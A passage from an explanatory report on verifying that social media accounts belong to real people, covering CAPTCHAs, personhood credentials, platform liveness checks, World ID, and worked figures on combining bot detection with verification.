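A social media company can act as the authority on its own platform, but it usually can't tell whether two sign-ups come from the same person, so it relies on others who might know. When it asks for a phone number, it is relying on phone companies. But one customer can easily get many numbers, as the low prices in the Cambridge data show.

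### CAPTCHAs

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI systems could already solve them. Models have become much more capable since then, so a solved puzzle is now very weak evidence that a user is human. Harder puzzles would probably shut out many people before they shut out the best AI.

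Even a puzzle that no AI could solve wouldn't stop a bot operator, because bots can forward CAPTCHAs to paid human solvers for a fraction of a cent each. A solver who needs ten seconds per puzzle can let in 2,880 accounts in an eight-hour day. Douceur found this weakness in tests that people don't all take at the same time.

### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues propose a digital credential that shows its holder is a person without revealing which person. They based the idea on two things they thought AI could not do, which were to pass as a person offline and to break strong cryptography. The credential would work like this:

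1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government or a private organisation. The issuer checks that the person is real and doesn't already have one of its credentials. Some part of the check has to depend on the physical world, for example an appointment, or a passport that once required one.
2. The person keeps the credential on a phone or computer. It expires, or the issuer checks the holder again from time to time, so that a stolen or sold credential doesn't work forever.
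3. When a website asks for proof, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website learns that the user has a valid credential, but not which one.
4. The device also gives the website a pseudonym that belongs to that credential and that website alone. The website can count how many accounts the holder has opened there. Other websites see different pseudonyms, so they can't work out that they have the same user, even if they share their records with one another and with the issuer.
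5. The website sets a limit, such as one or three verified accounts per credential. If it bans a holder, it can refuse that person's next sign-up too.

The assumption about cryptography may not hold for every method an issuer could choose. If AI found a weakness in the issuer's method, forged credentials would pass every check until the issuer replaced every credential it had issued.

Adler and colleagues want people to have a choice of issuers, so that no single institution controls who can take part online. Each issuer would give a person only one credential, but someone could collect several by going to different issuers. The table shows how many people's credentials an operator would need to verify all 50,000 bots on the example platform.

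| Issuers the platform accepts | Accounts per credential | Accounts per person | People needed for 50,000 bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 16,667 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 12,500 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 4,167 |

Even the most generous rule in the table would be a serious obstacle for an operator who can now verify accounts for 10 cents each. It would do little against a small campaign, because an operator with 12 accounts would need only one person.

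### What platforms ask for now

Platforms have so far introduced simpler checks. X began giving flagged accounts a liveness check in October 2026, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining liveness detection* that such checks test whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is physically present, rather than, for example, to a photograph. X's users can send a selfie video or unlock their device with Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint scanners. X plans to let them wave a hand at the camera instead.

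Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a similar policy in March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Reddit labels permitted automated accounts "[App]" and asks only accounts that seem "fishy" to prove that a human runs them. They can do so with Face ID or a passkey, a cryptographic key that users store and unlock on their devices, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Huffman's statement that Reddit wants to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". Reddit prefers outside verification services that don't tell it who its users are and don't learn what those users do on Reddit.

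Smith (2026) reports in *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans* that Meta introduced a selfie-based Facebook badge for real people in July 2026. Meta also asks for a video selfie or an identity document when it suspects that somebody has taken over an account. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* explains that software can compare the face with photos already on the profile. This comparison could expose a thief, but it would be less useful for an account whose photos never showed a real person.

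These checks are weaker than personhood credentials. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could produce convincing selfies and live video, and they urged standards bodies to reconsider how far to trust selfie checks. A passkey or Face ID avoids that problem, but it shows only that somebody unlocked a device, and the same person may have done so for 50 other accounts.

World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, also tries to check uniqueness. Its Orb, a metal sphere with cameras, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human, and World then issues a World ID, according to Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026). By October 2026, people in more than 150 countries could download the World ID app, but they still had to visit an Orb to get its proof that they were human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens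 Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

Adler and colleagues put World's sign-ups at 6 million in July 2024, the most of any system for proving that a user is human but far fewer than a large platform has. World has since formed partnerships with Tinder, Zoom and Docusign but has struggled to attract people, according to ZURB's *Your face is the new password reset*. In October 2026 Zoom's business customers gained access to a World ID check for video calls. Some of the first financial firms to sign up, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's digital token, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand.

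Some supporters of personhood credentials also have financial links to the likely issuers. *Personhood credentials* has three co-authors who worked at OpenAI, and it thanks an employee of World's parent company for his contributions. The paper doesn't endorse World or any other system, and it warns that tokens can complicate the relationship between an issuer and its users.

### Exclusion, privacy and dissent

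About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, so a credential that required one would shut them out. Platforms could reduce the harm by accepting credentials from other kinds of issuer and keeping basic services open to unverified users.

An optional credential can still become hard to refuse. Suppose 90% of the people on the example platform verify their accounts and none of the bots do. Bots then make up 34% of the unverified accounts, compared with 5% of all accounts. Readers would have good reason to distrust anyone without a credential, including the 95,000 people who couldn't get one or didn't want to. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that others might discount what these people write.

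The proposal also only partly protects privacy. Websites couldn't use the credential to track people across the internet, but they could still recognise them in other ways, such as by their browser settings. A dishonest website might also tell users that they must upload an identity document to renew their credential. Biometric systems carry a further risk, because people can't replace their irises if an issuer stores their scans and leaks them.

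Schroeder and colleagues warn that rules requiring real identities may deter bots but endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously, which personhood credentials would allow. Some people may still stay silent because they don't trust anonymity that depends on mathematics they can't check.

Anonymity also doesn't help people who can't get a credential. A hostile government could refuse to issue them to its critics, or keep out the equipment that a foreign issuer needs. It could also issue credentials in the names of people who don't exist and give them to its own bots. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits to catch dishonest issuers, but a government that runs influence operations is unlikely to admit honest auditors. Platforms would have to decide which governments' credentials to accept, and rejecting a government's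 credentials would shut out citizens who had no others.

### Credentials that change hands

Operators could buy, rent or steal credentials from real people. If a website lets people verify unlimited accounts with one credential, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where workers would verify accounts and hand them to AIs. A limit of one account per credential makes this much less profitable, since each worker has only one account to sell on each website.

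Frequent rechecks would also shorten the useful life of a stolen credential. They would do less to prevent renting, because a willing owner can come back for each recheck, and they would inconvenience everyone else. Issuers face a similar tradeoff when replacing lost credentials. Easy replacement leaves thieves with little to gain, but a person may be able to get a second credential by pretending to have lost the first. If replacement is hard, someone who loses a phone may lose access to important services.

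An account's owner can verify it honestly and then let software run it, without selling anything. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating app that bans AI from writing its users' messages. The credential shows that a person signed up, but not whether that person is still writing the messages a week later. To enforce its rule, the app would have to look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours.

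Verification therefore limits how many accounts a person can have, but it doesn't show who writes the posts. Adler and colleagues accept this, and argue that one verified account spreading falsehoods does much less damage than a thousand that appear to agree with one another. The limit wouldn't prevent the cyborg propaganda that Kunst and colleagues describe, because real supporters publish the AI-written posts from their own accounts and each of them would pass verification.

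### When ordinary people use agents

Many people who let software use their accounts don't want to manipulate anyone. In 2024 Adler and colleagues expected agents to account for a much larger share of internet activity, and noted that some people already had AI handle their dating apps.

Detectors will have trouble classifying such agents. An agent that posts through its user's account has that person's real history and followers. By Cresci and colleagues' broad definition, the account is partly a bot, and a detector of automation would be correct to flag it. But a platform would be wrong to remove it as a fake person. Schroeder and colleagues think personal AI could help people take part in politics when they lack time or don't speak the language well, provided the AI's role is clear and it doesn't impersonate anyone.

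Platforms treat automated accounts differently. When X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July, Nikita Bier objected to using AI to engage with users automatically and described X's value as "an authentic pulse on humanity", The News International reported. But X has also launched Grok chatbot accounts for businesses. Reddit concentrates on whether a person is behind an account and lets each community make its own rules about AI-written posts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. Its "[App]" label suits an account that is always automated better than one whose owner writes in the morning and hands over to an agent at night.

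Adler and colleagues suggest that agents could carry proof that they act for a real person, without naming that person. A website could then see that 40 agents in an auction all belonged to one bidder, and suspend the bidder's right to send agents if the agents broke the rules. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World has outlined checks for agents acting on a person's behalf, and that its new tools for banks include a way to verify them. These methods help with agents that identify themselves, but an operator whose agents pose as people would not use them.

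### Whether "bot or human" is still the right question

Automation, deception and scale used to occur together often enough that a platform could find deception and scale by looking for automation. The table separates the three.

| Case | Does software post? | Does it mislead people about who is behind it? | Does one party control many accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's headline feed | Yes | No | No |
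| Person whose agent answers messages | Partly | Only if readers expect the person to be writing | No |
| Staff paid to run invented personas | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI swarm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A perfect test for automation would flag a newspaper's automated account but clear people who are paid to run invented personas. Adler and colleagues note that operators have long paid people in low-wage countries to do this. A perfect test for AI-written text would also miss bots that only repost what real people have written, even though such bots can make a minority opinion look popular.

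For manipulation, it is better to ask whether somebody is secretly controlling many accounts that appear independent. Schroeder and colleagues similarly argue that platforms should look at where posts come from and how accounts coordinate, so that nobody has to judge which opinions are true. Limits on accounts per person directly restrict how many one person can control. They also apply to human staff, whom a bot detector would miss.

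Whether an account is a bot still matters where people care about talking to a person. Someone on a dating app or in a bereavement group may feel deceived by a single AI, even if its operator has no other accounts. Adler and colleagues suggest that governments might give people a right to deal only with other people in some situations. To enforce such a right, platforms would need to know whether a person or an AI was writing, and checking a credential at sign-up doesn't establish that.

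### Whom to check

X and Reddit use bot detectors to choose which accounts must prove they are run by a human. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) criticises Reddit for this because a planted account that raises no suspicion is never checked, though checking every account also has drawbacks.

The detector from the start of the report catches 90% of the bots on the example platform and wrongly flags 2% of the people. Suppose that 5% of bots can pass a liveness check and 3% of people fail it or give up.

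| What the platform does | Bots removed | People removed | People among those removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every flagged account | 45,000 | 19,000 | 30% |
| Checks flagged accounts and removes those that fail | 42,750 | 570 | 1.3% |
| Checks every account and removes those that fail | 47,500 | 28,500 | 38% |

Asking only flagged accounts to prove they are human spares almost all wrongly flagged people from removal and lets few bots through. This is the best reply to the claim that detection will produce too many false accusations. Checking every account would remove 4,750 more bots, but it would also remove 50 times as many people as checking only flagged accounts.

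The result depends on both the detector and the check. If AI improved until half of the bots could pass the check, the platform would remove only 22,500 of the flagged bots. If the detector got worse and flagged only half of the bots, the other 25,000 would never have to take the check.

Verification can help detectors in return. A platform could check a random sample of accounts and use the share that failed to estimate the base rate of bots. With the failure rates above, 7.6% of the sample would fail if 5% of accounts were bots. The estimate would be too low if more bots could pass than the platform realised. If half of them passed, the platform would estimate that 2.6% of accounts were bots instead of 5%.

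A platform also needs to detect misuse after it verifies an account. Suppose an operator runs 5,000 accounts, each on a different rented credential, and the platform finds and bans 4% of them each day. A banned credential can't open another account there, so the operator has to recruit 200 new people a day, or 73,000 a year, to replace the banned accounts. If the platform stopped looking for misuse, the first 5,000 people would be enough for as long as they were willing to renew their credentials.
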